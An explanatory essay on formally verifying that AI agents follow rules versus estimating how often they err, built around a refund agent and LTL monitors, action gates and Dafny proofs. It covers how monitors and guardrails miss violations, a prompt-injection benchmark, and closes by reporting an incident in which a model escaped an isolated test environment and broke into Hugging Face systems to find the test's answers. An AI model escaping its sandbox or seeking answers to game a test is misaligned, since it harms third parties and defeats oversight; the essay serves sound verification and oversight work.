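# Verifying That AI Agents Follow Rules Versus Predicting Their Probabilistic Behaviour

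## Following rules and having predictable behaviour are different properties

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing actions step by step. It calls a software tool, reads the result, and picks the next call until the task is done. Companies use agents in customer service, software engineering and healthcare, where a wrong action can be impossible to undo (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Safe LLM Agents*). So people who deploy an agent want some assurance beforehand about what it will do.

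Formal verification and auditing compare an agent with written rules, while statistics and probability models estimate how often the agent will do a given thing. The two approaches are easy to confuse because "the agent never pays a refund without checking who is asking" sounds much like "the agent rarely pays a refund it shouldn't". But an agent can check who is asking every time and still often pay refunds it shouldn't. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025), a proposal for monitoring agents while they run, argues that checking whether an agent conforms to rules "cannot provide a map to predict where the agent is likely to go".

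### A refund agent and its three rules

Suppose an online shop hands its refund requests to an agent. The agent has tools to authenticate a customer, look up an order, read the refund policy, pay a refund, ask a human for approval and write to the customer. The shop sets three rules:

- **R1.** Authenticate the customer before any refund.
- **R2.** Pay no single refund above $500 without human approval.
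- **R3.** Eventually confirm every refund to the customer.

A *run* is one complete execution of the agent, and a *trace* is the recorded sequence of actions and results in that run. For a customer whose $64 kettle arrived broken, the trace might be: authenticate, match found; look up order, kettle, $64; pay refund, $64; send confirmation. A *rule* is a requirement that a trace either satisfies or violates, and this trace satisfies all three rules.

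*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009), a paper on what security policies can express, treats a rule of this kind as the set *P* of traces it allows, and a system as the set *T* of traces it can produce. The system satisfies the rule when *T* ⊆ *P*, that is, when every trace it can produce is allowed. This definition does not depend on how often any trace occurs.

Now suppose the customer's kettle is two years old, well outside the refund policy. The agent authenticates the customer, pays the $64 anyway and sends a polite confirmation. R1, R2 and R3 all hold, but the shop has paid someone who wasn't entitled to a refund. This is a *permitted error*, an unwanted outcome that breaks none of the written rules.

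Test scenarios also show that an authenticated customer may not be entitled to a refund. In one trace from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a customer passes authentication by supplying a matching email and billing address. But the customer's profile carries a critical risk rating and a watchlist flag, and the shop's policy refuses refunds to customers with either. The agent noticed this and did not issue the refund, but R1 would not have caught the error if it had.

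R3 also has a gap, because it requires a confirmation for every refund but not a refund for every confirmation. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task in which a user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, but none of the agent's tools can issue a credit. A correct reply does not confirm one. An agent that did would mislead the customer but still satisfy R1 to R3, because the trace would contain no refund. The permitted error that matters most to the shop, though, is a refund under $500 to someone not entitled to it.

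### Why the same request gives different runs

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each one, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, which in principle should make the output repeatable.

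In practice, a model set to temperature zero often returns different texts for the same request. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, reports that 1,000 identical requests to one model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because a server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size varies with traffic. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. When the laboratory rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts were identical, but generating them took longer.

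A small early difference in an agent's behaviour can grow, since each action shapes what the model reads next. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested agents built on four models, running each agent ten times on the same 200 research questions. The agents averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions per ten runs, depending on the model. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) examined 1,140 runs of agents with simulated tools that always return the same answer to the same call, so any difference had to come from the model. On a scale where 1 means that every run calls the same tools in the same order, the average was 0.87. Agreement between the arguments, the values the agent passes to a tool, was lower, at 0.69.

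Yagubyan considers the variation in arguments mostly harmless, because it did not predict whether the agent completed the task. That may hold for the tasks in the study, such as searching email and booking meetings, where two differently worded queries can do the same job. It is less comforting for refunds: the amount is an argument. (The models in both experiments are also some way behind the current ones, so the figures are better evidence that runs differ than of how much they differ today.)

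The shop would see many different runs even if the model had no randomness, because customers describe the same broken kettle in different words, some of them lie, and the order database sometimes times out. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that most handled failing tools well, but that sensitivity to reworded instructions varied a lot between models. The shop therefore faces a *distribution* of runs, meaning all the possible runs and their probabilities, given the agent and the customers and conditions it meets.

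### Safety rules and liveness rules

R1 and R3 differ in when a violation can be detected. Suppose the agent pays a refund at step 3 without having authenticated anyone at steps 1 or 2. This violates R1, and nothing later in the run can undo the violation. R1 and R2 are *safety rules*, meaning that something must never happen, so a finite part of a run can show a violation.

Suppose the refund goes out at step 3 and the customer has heard nothing by step 40. R3 has not yet been broken, because the confirmation may still come at step 41. R3 is a *liveness rule*, meaning that something must eventually happen, so no unfinished run can show its violation. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) restates Alpern and Schneider's standard definitions. A finite beginning of a trace can refute a safety property, but any finite trace can be continued in a way that satisfies a liveness property. Alpern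 and Schneider also proved that every property of single traces is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property, which covers any rule of the kind the shop has written.

Real runs end, and Clarkson and Schneider treat a finished run as repeating its last state forever. On that reading, a run that ends without a confirmation has broken R3. A shop would more likely write a deadline into the rule. "Confirm within 24 hours" is a safety rule, because once 24 hours have passed without a confirmation, the record shows the breach.

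In this technical sense, "safety" has no connection with harm, so a ban on exclamation marks in messages would also be a safety rule. The word has a different meaning in work on reliability. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), for example, describes safety in terms of how probable violations are and what they lead to.

### Two agents that obey every rule

Suppose the shop tries two agents, A and B, on the same stream of customers. Neither can violate R1, R2 or R3, so both get a perfect score in an audit against those rules. Agent A pays a refund to someone not entitled to it in 1 run of 1,000, and agent B does so in 1 run of 10. At 10,000 requests a month and an average wrong refund of $60, A costs the shop about $600 a month and B about $60,000.

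If an auditor sees one trace containing a wrong refund, and both agents handle equally many requests, the odds are 100 to 1 that B produced it. But the trace itself may contain nothing that identifies the agent. B's rate of 1 in 10 is a property of the distribution of its runs, not of any single run.

The distinction is older than language models. Wayne's *Hypermodeling Hyperproperties* illustrates it with web servers. "We always complete every request" is a liveness property, and a maximum response time of under 10 milliseconds is a safety property. An *average* response time of under 10 milliseconds is neither, since whether one slow response is acceptable depends on all the others. Clarkson and Schneider call a property of the whole set of traces a *hyperproperty*, and they use mean response time as an example. They also show that the wording of a policy matters. A single execution can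 violate a policy that requires the mean within each execution to stay below one second, but if the policy uses the mean over all executions, a system with a few very slow ones may pass.

Still, the two levels connect. "The agent paid a wrong refund" is true or false of a given run, once someone has established the facts. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018), in *HyperPCTL*, define the probability of such a statement in the way standard for Markov chains, which are models with a list of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them:

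$$\Pr(\varphi) = \Pr\{\text{runs in which } \varphi \text{ is true}\}$$

Rule checking determines whether each run of an agent follows a rule. The probability that the agent follows the rule is the sum of the probabilities of the runs that do, and rule checking doesn't provide those probabilities.

Even listing every run that each agent could produce might not distinguish A from B. They might have the same list, including the wrong refunds, and differ only in how often each run occurs. Clarkson and Schneider's framework can represent probabilistic systems, but only by including the probabilities in the description of each state. Without those probabilities, A and B would be the same system in the framework.

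Predictable behaviour can also be bad. If B's rate holds steady at 1 in 10, the shop can budget for it quite accurately. Mehta found that models behaved consistently but gave a wrong answer on between 5.5 and 10 per cent of questions, depending on the model. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is how often it succeeds. An agent that always fails therefore scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0.

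### What follows from a proof, and from a clean record

*V* is the set of runs that violate at least one rule, and *W* is the set of runs with a wrong refund. A formal proof that covers every run shows that *V* is empty, so Pr(*V*) = 0, provided the proof's assumptions hold for the agent as deployed. Under those assumptions, a change in which customers turn up or what they write can't cause a violation, because no possible run breaks a rule. The assumptions are the weak point, and Koohestani warns that real-world use may invalidate a proof made before deployment.

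A set of clean runs cannot show that the violation rate is zero. An agent that breaks R1 in 1 run of 1,000 will get through 100 test runs without a violation about 90 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). A clean record can put an upper bound on the violation rate at a stated level of confidence, and more clean runs lower that bound, but never to zero.

For wrong refunds the relation that matters is

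$$W \subseteq V \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr(W) \le \Pr(V).$$

If every wrong refund breaks some rule, a limit on violations also limits wrong refunds. Otherwise the inequality can fail, as it does for A and B. Pr(*V*) is zero for both, but Pr(*W*) is 0.001 for one and 0.1 for the other. Dantas and colleagues allow for this by counting a task as a success only if the agent completed it correctly *and* satisfied the safety property.

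An error is permitted only if no rule covers it, so the obvious remedy is to write more rules. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, required correct transaction amounts in a simulated customer-service desk, so a wrong charge or refund counted as a violation. This was the most common violation across all the models they tested.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives a measured example of what an added rule does, using a simulated support desk whose procedure resembles the refund agent's. Mohammadi copied correct runs, planted one fault in each copy (50 faults of each of six types) and ran a checker with eight rules over the results. The checker caught all 200 faults of four types but none of the 100 faults of the other two, which no rule covered. In one of the missed types, the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. In the other, it added an invented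 promise to its reply, such as saying it had cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the trace.

Mohammadi then wrote a ninth rule requiring the tools in a set order. It caught all 50 runs with the skipped policy and flagged none of the correct scripted runs. But when a real model drove the agent, the rule also flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original eight had passed. Some of those may have been real faults and others harmless detours, and the count doesn't distinguish them. A stricter rule permits fewer errors but can also flag acceptable runs.

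The detection figures also don't give a failure rate. The checker caught two thirds of the planted faults, but that share depends on Mohammadi having planted equal numbers of each type. In 60 runs without planted faults, the model broke the rules or reached the wrong outcome in 13, each time by stopping too early. That count leaves out any faults of the two types that the checker could not detect.

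No rule over traces can catch every wrong refund. The shop can require the agent to read the policy, get a "yes" from an eligibility tool and ask for a photograph. But the trace doesn't show whether the kettle was broken when it arrived, and a customer who lies well leaves the same record as one who tells the truth. To learn how often wrong refunds happen, someone has to investigate a sample of refunds and count the wrong ones.

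## Turning a written rule into a check on an agent's actions

Before a program can check the rule "authenticate the customer before any refund", someone has to decide which events the rule refers to and write it as a formula over those events. A program then turns this into a small state machine that checks the agent's run against the formula, and a *labelling* step decides which of the events occurred at each point in the run. A mistake at any stage produces a verdict about a rule other than the one intended.

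The refund agent's rules need five labels, each true or false at a given step:

- *auth*: the agent authenticates the customer and finds a match.
- *refund*: the agent pays a refund.
- *large*: the agent pays a refund above $500.
- *approved*: a human has already approved the refund paid at this step.
- *confirm*: the agent sends the customer a confirmation.

### The formulas

In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) audit and monitor agents with linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing the order of events in a single sequence. LTL adds four operators to the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→).

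| Operator | Read as | True at a given step when |
|---|---|---|
| ○ *p* | next *p* | *p* is true at the following step |
| ◇ *p* | eventually *p* | *p* is true at this step or some later one |
| □ *p* | always *p* | *p* is true at this step and every later one |
| *p* U *q* | *p* until *q* | *q* is true now or later, and *p* is true at every step before that |

The three rules then become:

$$R1:\quad (\neg \textit{refund}\ \mathcal{U}\ \textit{auth}) \lor \Box \neg \textit{refund}$$

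$$R2:\quad \Box(\textit{large} \rightarrow \textit{approved})$$

$$R3:\quad \Box(\textit{refund} \rightarrow \Diamond \textit{confirm})$$

R1 reads "no refund until authentication, or no refund at all". The second half is needed because "until" on its own requires authentication to happen eventually. Without the second half, a run in which a customer asks about delivery times and leaves would count as a violation.

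Writing the formula also requires deciding what the English sentence left open. This version of R1 accepts one authentication for the whole run, which works only if no second customer can join the conversation. For R2, "no large refund until an approval" would let a single approval cover every later large refund. The label *approved* avoids this, but the program that computes it has to look back through the run and match each approval to its refund.

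### Three verdicts on one trace

LTL describes infinite sequences, but a monitor has only the trace of steps so far, so Alamdari and colleagues use three verdicts. A rule is *satisfied* if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies it, *violated* if none does, and *undecided* otherwise.

Suppose a customer returns a $620 coffee machine and the agent refunds it without asking a human.

| Step | Action | Labels | R1 | R2 | R3 |
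|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up order: coffee machine, $620 | none | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 2 | Authenticate customer: match found | *auth* | satisfied | undecided | undecided |
| 3 | Pay refund: $620 | *refund*, *large* | satisfied | violated | undecided |
| 4 | Send confirmation | *confirm* | satisfied | violated | undecided |

A monitor can compute these verdicts with an automaton, a machine that moves between a set of states as labels arrive. The automaton for R1 starts in a waiting state. The label *auth* moves it to "satisfied", *refund* moves it to "violated", and any other label leaves it waiting. Both end states are permanent. R2's automaton has only a starting state and "violated". It has no "satisfied" state because another large refund could always follow.

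The automaton for R3 has two states, "nothing owed" and "confirmation owed". A refund moves it to the second state and a confirmation moves it back, but neither state is final. The verdict at step 4 is still "undecided" because the agent might pay another refund and fail to confirm it.

R3 has a definite verdict once the run ends. Dantas and colleagues define compliance using a version of LTL for finite traces, in which "eventually" means "before the trace ends". Under that definition, the four-step trace satisfies R3.

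Instead of building an automaton, Alamdari and colleagues rewrite the formula after each step so that it contains only what the rest of the run must satisfy. After the refund at step 3, R3 becomes

$$\Diamond \textit{confirm} \land \Box(\textit{refund} \rightarrow \Diamond \textit{confirm}),$$

meaning "send a confirmation, and keep following the original rule". The confirmation at step 4 removes the first part. A formula that shrinks to "true" gives the verdict "satisfied", and one that shrinks to "false" gives "violated". The method costs a little precision, because it can occasionally return "undecided" when the outcome is already fixed. In exchange, an operator can read off what the agent still owes, and the shop can add a rule without rebuilding the others.

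### How labelling errors reach the verdict

Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor never returns a wrong "satisfied" or "violated" as long as the labels are perfect. This assumption is reasonable for some labels. For example, if the agent pays refunds through a tool, a few lines of code can read the amount from the call and set *refund* and *large*.

The label *confirm* is harder to apply because someone or something has to read the message. "Your $620 is on its way" is a confirmation, but "we've taken care of everything" may not be. One example rule from Alamdari and colleagues requires an agent to "warmly greet" each customer. To check that rule, the shop would first have to decide what counts as warm.

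A language model can do this reading. Alamdari and colleagues tested six models as labellers in three simulated environments. The models labelled between 98 and 99 per cent of propositions correctly in a science laboratory, and between 87 and 99 per cent in a cooking game. In a truck-delivery task all six scored between 77 and 79 per cent, and the largest model scored only about one point higher than the smallest. These are older models, so current ones may do better. Despite the labelling errors, using a model only to label propositions and logic to check their order detected violations more reliably than asking a model to judge the whole log.

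When violations are rare, even a small labelling error rate can produce more false violations than real ones. Suppose the agent pays one refund in each of 1,000 runs and forgets the confirmation in one. If the labeller recognises 98 per cent of confirmations, it will miss about 20 of the 999 real ones. The audit will then report about 21 violations of R3 instead of one, a rate of 2.1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. Labelling errors can also hide violations. If the agent wrote "we're looking into it" in the one bad run and the labeller counts that as a confirmation, the run passes.

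For rules of the form "never do this", false alarms accumulate with the length of the run. Take a rule that the agent must never promise a refund it has not paid, and a labeller that wrongly sees such a promise in 1 per cent of harmless messages. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run with *n* harmless messages is

$$1 - 0.99^{\,n},$$

which is about 5 per cent for 5 messages and 18 per cent for 20. If the labeller were wrong about 22 per cent of messages, roughly the error rate in the truck task, 5 messages would be enough to produce a false alarm in 71 per cent of clean runs. Real errors are probably not independent, since a labeller that misreads a stock phrase will misread it every time. That would concentrate the false alarms in the runs that contain the phrase.

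Because "violated" is a permanent verdict, one wrong label also marks the rest of the run as violating the rule. Alamdari and colleagues restart the formula after each verdict so that the monitor can count separate violations, but the false violation is still counted. To estimate the actual violation rate from the flagged runs, the shop would have to read a sample of both flagged and unflagged runs by hand and measure how often the labeller errs in each direction.

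### Correct checks that miss the intent

Even with perfect labels and a faithful formula, a check can pass behaviour the shop wanted to stop. Suppose a customer returns two $400 jackets and the agent pays two separate refunds. Neither is above $500, so *large* is false both times and R2 holds, even though the shop has paid out $800 without a human looking at it.

The check worked correctly, because R2 only covers single refunds. If the shop wanted a human to review any customer whose refunds add up to more than $500, it needed a rule about the total. Alamdari and colleagues list both kinds of rule among their examples from finance: one requires human authorisation for any transaction above $10,000, and another forbids transactions that exceed an account's daily limit. LTL has no arithmetic, so a program has to add up the refunds and set a label such as *over_limit*. If the customer can request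 the second refund in a new run the next day, that program needs the shop's payment records as well as the trace.

A rule can also hold because the situation it covers never arises. Suppose the shop requires that the agent must have looked up every policy clause it cites in an answer:

$$\Box(\textit{cite} \rightarrow \textit{looked\_up}).$$

An agent that cites nothing satisfies this rule. It can turn a customer away with "sorry, you're not eligible", give no source, and still pass. Logicians say that the rule holds *vacuously*. Adding a second rule that requires a citation in every refusal fixes this. R1 to R3 have the same weakness, since an agent that never pays a refund satisfies all three.

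### Machine translation of rules

Most shops lack the expertise to write formulas, so an obvious shortcut is to give a language model the policy manual and ask it for them. The model may return a well-formed formula that means something different from the rule. For example, it might translate R1 as □(*auth* → ◇*refund*), which requires the agent to pay a refund to everyone it authenticates. An agent that pays refunds without ever authenticating anyone would satisfy this formula vacuously, and the audit would report full compliance.

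The most systematic evidence on how often this happens comes from a review by Dantas and colleagues. They searched six databases between 20 and 29 May 2026 for work on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for language-model agents, and kept 38 of the 71 records left after removing duplicates. The studies' methods and measures differed too much to combine their results into one estimate, so the review describes the results and grades the evidence for each main claim.

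One person did the original screening. In September, three authors screened 37 records from a repeated search and agreed well (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But they also found 11 relevant records that the review had missed, and all three rejected 3 studies it had included. Those three studies cover translating English into temporal logic in general, without agents, and the review's evidence on LTL translation relies on them.

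The review's headline figure is that models translated between 24.8 and 34.2 per cent of planning tasks correctly. Both numbers come from one benchmark, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tests translation into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL problem file states a starting situation and a goal, and a planning program searches for actions that lead from one to the other. The tasks involved stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles.

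To score a translation, Zuo and colleagues converted the model's file and the correct file into graphs, filled in any facts the goal implied, and checked whether the two graphs had the same structure. Differently worded files therefore counted as equal if they described the same problem. Of the files GPT-4o wrote, 96.1 per cent were valid PDDL and 94.4 per cent described a problem a planner could solve, but only 24.8 per cent described the right problem. The best result, 34.2 per cent, came from a smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, after extra training on the task.

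These figures probably understate how well current models translate. Many errors came from models declaring types for objects in domains that don't use types, and scores rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored those declarations. The models also date from 2024. For LTL, which is closer to what the shop needs, the review reports that between 44.4 and 86.11 per cent of translations were correct, depending on how the translation tool resolved ambiguous wording. The gap between 94.4 and 24.8 per cent is the more lasting result, because it means that a formula running without errors is very weak evidence that it is the right one.

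Dantas and colleagues graded the certainty of nine principal claims using GRADE, a four-level scale from medicine. None reached "High", two reached "Moderate" and seven got the lowest grade, "Very Low", which means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The PDDL range is among the seven. One of the two "Moderate" claims is that models write syntactically correct LTL more than 90 per cent of the time, so there is better evidence that the formulas parse than there is for how often they have the right meaning.

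Even those grades are somewhat generous. GRADE normally starts observational evidence at "Low", but Dantas and colleagues started every claim at "High", reasoning that a benchmark is closer to a controlled study. They advise readers who prefer the stricter rule to move each grade down one level.

### Checking the checks with a logic solver

If nobody has a correct formula to compare with, one option is to produce two descriptions of the same rules separately and look for disagreements. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, do this to build tests for agents from procedural manuals. Their system picks a few related passages from a manual and has a language model, GPT-5.4, invent a concrete task that falls under them. The model then writes two things:

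- a set of checks on the agent's trace, such as "the agent calls this tool" or "this call comes before that one";
- a *world model*, which lists facts that can change during a run and, for each tool, what must be true before the agent uses it and what becomes true afterwards.

A program translates the checks and the world model into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, a solver that either finds values that make a set of formulas true or shows that none exist. Z3 first looks for a trace that passes all the checks but uses a tool when the world model forbids it. Such a trace suggests that the checks are too weak or the world model too strict. Later, for each check, Z3 looks for a trace that the world model allows but that fails only that check. Finding one suggests that the check is too strict. When Z3 finds a conflict, a language model decides whether the checks or the world model are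 at fault and proposes a repair.

In one case, the task was to supply an employee with a monitor that was in stock. The checks required the agent to look up the inventory and assign someone to fetch the monitor, but didn't specify which to do first. Z3 returned a two-step trace in which the agent assigned the person before looking up the inventory. This trace passed the checks but violated the world model, so the system added a check requiring the lookup to come first.

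Some of MANTRA's checks also guard against vacuous passes. "Precedes" and "follows" checks fail unless both calls occur, whereas "before" and "after" checks pass if the agent never makes the call in question. The difference matters in practice. When Anand and colleagues ran six mostly small models on the finished tests, 58 per cent of the 10,895 check failures occurred because the agent never made a required call, and only 2 per cent because it made the right calls in the wrong order.

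The system generated 703 test cases in six domains, including airline bookings, retail and cabin safety, and 285 reached the final benchmark. Anand and colleagues allowed up to five rounds of repair and discarded the cases that still had conflicts. They attribute most of these conflicts to ambiguity in the manuals. They also read every case that had passed automatically and removed a few with technical faults, such as a check that required an exact string. They found no case in which the checks and the world model shared a mistake.

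A benchmark can reasonably discard the hard cases because it needs only enough good tests. But the ambiguous passages of a shop's manual still apply to its customers, so a shop that wants to check its own agent would have to resolve them by hand. Anand and colleagues provide an interface for this.

Finding no conflict between the two descriptions also doesn't prove that they agree or that they match the manual. Z3 searched only traces of up to 16 steps, so it would miss a conflict that takes 17 steps to appear. The world model covers only the passages the system picked, so both descriptions may leave out an exception stated elsewhere in the manual. The same language model wrote both descriptions from the same text, so if it misread a sentence the same way twice, Z3 would find no conflict.

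The solver also has no access to what the shop wanted. If the manual contained R2 as written, the checks and the world model would both require approval for any single refund above $500. Z3 would find them consistent, and the two $400 refunds would still go through.

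## Proving before deployment that a rule cannot be broken

A proof that an agent never breaks a rule has to cover every run the agent could produce. Nobody can yet give such a proof for a language model itself. Its behaviour depends on billions of parameters set during training, and there is no known way to prove from them that the model will never, for example, propose a refund too early.

One way around this is to fix the agent's workflow in advance. A *model checker*, a program that explores every state a finite system can reach, can then search the workflow for a path that breaks a rule and return the steps of any it finds. Dantas and colleagues found that 15 of the 38 studies in their review check an agent before it acts, and that most of these need a finite workflow written out beforehand. But a team that writes out every path loses most of the flexibility it wanted from a language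 model.

The other way is to prove something about the software around the model instead of the model itself. The model only proposes actions, and an *action gate* carries out or refuses each one. The gate is ordinary code, so ordinary verification methods work on it. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, do this in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They declare the language model as a procedure with no body, so the verifier must account for every action the procedure could return. The proof therefore doesn't assume that the model is competent or honest.

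### A proof for the refund agent

The refund agent's gate must track two variables during a run. *Authenticated* is true or false. *Approvals* lists the large refunds that a human has approved but the gate has not yet paid. The gate also logs every action it carries out.

| The model proposes to | The gate carries it out if | Change to the gate's memory |
|---|---|---|
| authenticate a customer | always | *authenticated* becomes true if the tool finds a match |
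| ask a human to approve a refund | always | a "yes" adds the order and amount to *approvals* |
| pay a refund | *authenticated* is true, and the amount is at most $500 or *approvals* lists this order and amount | the gate deletes the approval it used |
| look up an order, read the policy, write to the customer | always | none |
| do anything else | never | none |

The proof needs an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start of every run and stays true after every step. Here it has four parts:

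- Every refund in the log comes after an authentication (R1).
- Every refund above $500 in the log comes after its own approval (R2).
- If *authenticated* is true, the log contains an authentication.
- Every entry in *approvals* matches an approval in the log that no refund has used.

At the start of a run the log and *approvals* are empty and *authenticated* is false, so all four parts hold.

Now assume they hold at some later point, and let the model propose any action. If the gate refuses, nothing changes. If the gate authenticates a customer or obtains an approval, it updates its memory and its log together and adds no refund to the log. Looking up an order or writing a message affects neither rule.

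The remaining case is a refund, which the gate pays only if *authenticated* is true. The log then already contains an authentication, so R1 still holds. For a refund above $500, the gate also requires an entry in *approvals*, which matches an unused approval in the log, so R2 still holds. The gate then deletes the entry so that no later refund can use it. By induction, the invariant holds after any number of steps.

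The proof fails without the last two parts of the invariant, because the step has to work from every state that satisfies the invariant, including states that never occur in practice. If the invariant consisted only of R1 and R2, one such state would have *authenticated* set to true and an empty log, and a refund from that state would break R1.

A model checker could prove the same result if the shop simplified the gate to finitely many states, for example by sorting amounts into "up to $500" and "above $500". The deductive proof covers every amount and every run length without that simplification. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) uses the same kind of induction on run length for a different gate, assuming that natural language has already been translated correctly into formal terms.

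### Why R3 needs the gate to act

The method fails for R3, which requires the agent to eventually confirm every refund, because refusing actions can't make the model propose a confirmation. The model could authenticate a customer, pay the $64 for the kettle, and then look up the same order again and again. The gate would permit each of these actions, and the customer would never receive a confirmation.

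A 24-hour deadline doesn't fix this, because what breaks it is the passing of time, which the gate can't refuse.

The shop can solve this by having the gate itself send a standard confirmation as part of paying each refund. "Every refund in the log has a confirmation" then becomes another part of the invariant, and the payment step preserves it. The proof now depends on the gate finishing every refund it starts, so if the server crashes between the payment and the message, the gate must find the unfinished refund when it restarts. The proof covers only sending the message, which may still end up in a spam folder.

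### Proofs of the gate, the policy and the plan

Moon and Varshney applied their method to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents in which the model can propose four kinds of action. They proved that the agent reads files only inside a chosen folder, calls only tools on an approved list, and stops after a set number of steps. Dafny first proves that the rules hold in a simplified description of the gate, whatever the model proposes, and then that every step of a detailed description matches a step of the simplified one. Dafny also translates the verified program into the Python code that runs.

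Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked them. In four runs on two example agents, Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the agent. The language models used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run. These figures show that such proofs now take fairly little compute for small frameworks, but they don't measure how well an agent behaves behind the gate.

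One of the accepted specifications contained a rule that restricted nothing. The template for the safety rules had no field for the sensitive actions of the second agent, which retrieves documents. When the language model was given the agent's code, it left the closest field blank, so the rule about that field was vacuously true. The specification still passed three automatic quality checks, including one meant to catch vacuous specifications. When Moon and Varshney hid the code at that stage, the model used the field for the sensitive actions, and the rule was no longer vacuous.

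Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, prove a smaller piece of software, the function that decides whether to allow an action. A language model writes this function in Python from a rule in English, along with conditions that the function must meet. After a round of clarifying questions and tests, a verifier called Nagini tries to prove a statement of the form

$$\{P\}\ \textit{policy}\ \{Q\},$$

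meaning that if *P* is true when the function starts, *Q* is true when it finishes. For R2, *Q* could be "the answer is 'deny' if the amount is above $500 and nobody has approved it". The proved function then runs as a monitor in front of the agent's actions.

The function takes the refund amount as input, and a language model extracts this amount from the agent's text while the agent is running. The proof doesn't cover the extraction. If the model reads $620 as $62, the function correctly allows a refund of $62, and the shop pays $620.

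Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on a benchmark of attacks, such as malicious instructions hidden in the results of a tool call. Without any defence, an average of 50 to 64 per cent of attacks succeeded, depending on the model driving the agent. No attacks succeeded against either VeriGuard or a plain guardrail, in which a language model read the same information and judged each action without any proof. However, agents completed more of their tasks with VeriGuard, between 57 and 85 per cent, compared with 40 to 68 per cent with the guardrail.

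Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, and the attack success rate reached zero before they added formal verification. This result is therefore not evidence that the proof reduces attacks. The proof contributes by covering inputs that no test tried.

A proved function can still give wrong answers if it implements the wrong rule or receives the wrong inputs. On a second benchmark, which covers web tasks that only certain users may perform, VeriGuard missed 1 per cent of the forbidden actions with two of the three models, and between 5 and 9 per cent of its refusals were mistakes across all three. The system also has to enforce the function's verdict. In the attack tests, 11.9 per cent of attacks succeeded when the system only told the agent about a violation and asked for a new plan.

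*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) also proves properties of the agent's plan. The model first writes the plan as a graph of steps and conditions. Before any tool runs, Dafny checks that every call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it satisfies the rules. If a check fails, the model gets an explanation and tries again, up to eight times. While the agent runs, a monitor tests each actual call against the same rules and blocks any that would break one.

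Dafny can check a plan against R3 by verifying that every path with a refund also contains a later confirmation. But the agent can depart from its plan, so Soteria checks again for missing follow-up actions at the end of the task, when the refund has already gone out.

He and colleagues measured what each component adds by counting rule violations over 50 airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
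|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 27 |
| Verified plan | 10 | 24 |
| Verified plan built from reusable parts | 12 | 22 |
| The same, with the monitor | 0 | 0 |

The proof of the plan removed few violations, and the monitor removed the rest. Each task was attempted only once, so some of the differences between the first three rows may be due to chance. A proof about a plan constrains the agent only to the extent that something makes the agent follow the plan.

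Across 207 tasks in airline service, retail and office work such as file handling, no model broke a rule under Soteria. The best alternative kept 93 per cent of tasks free of violations. Soteria's design comes close to guaranteeing zero violations, because the monitor blocks calls using the same formulas that He and colleagues used for scoring. They also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the original set did not fully match the policies.

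The share of tasks completed, which is more informative about the agents, ranged from 9.3 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the office tasks to 90.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 in retail. An agent can therefore follow every rule and still fail about nine tasks in ten. The plans did help, since the best alternative for Opus 4.6 in retail completed only 46.5 per cent of tasks. Without a plan, that model often gathered everything it needed for an exchange and then handed the customer to a human.

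### What has to be true outside the proof

The proof for the refund agent assumes that every refund passes through the gate. If the agent can also run arbitrary commands on a machine that stores the payment password, it can pay refunds without the gate. The same limit applies to commercial gates. The one AWS sells, described in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, enforces rules only on the tool traffic that customers route through it.

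An agent may also find a route nobody knew about. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model was taking a cybersecurity test in a supposedly isolated environment. The model exploited an unknown flaw in the isolation software, reached the internet, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers.

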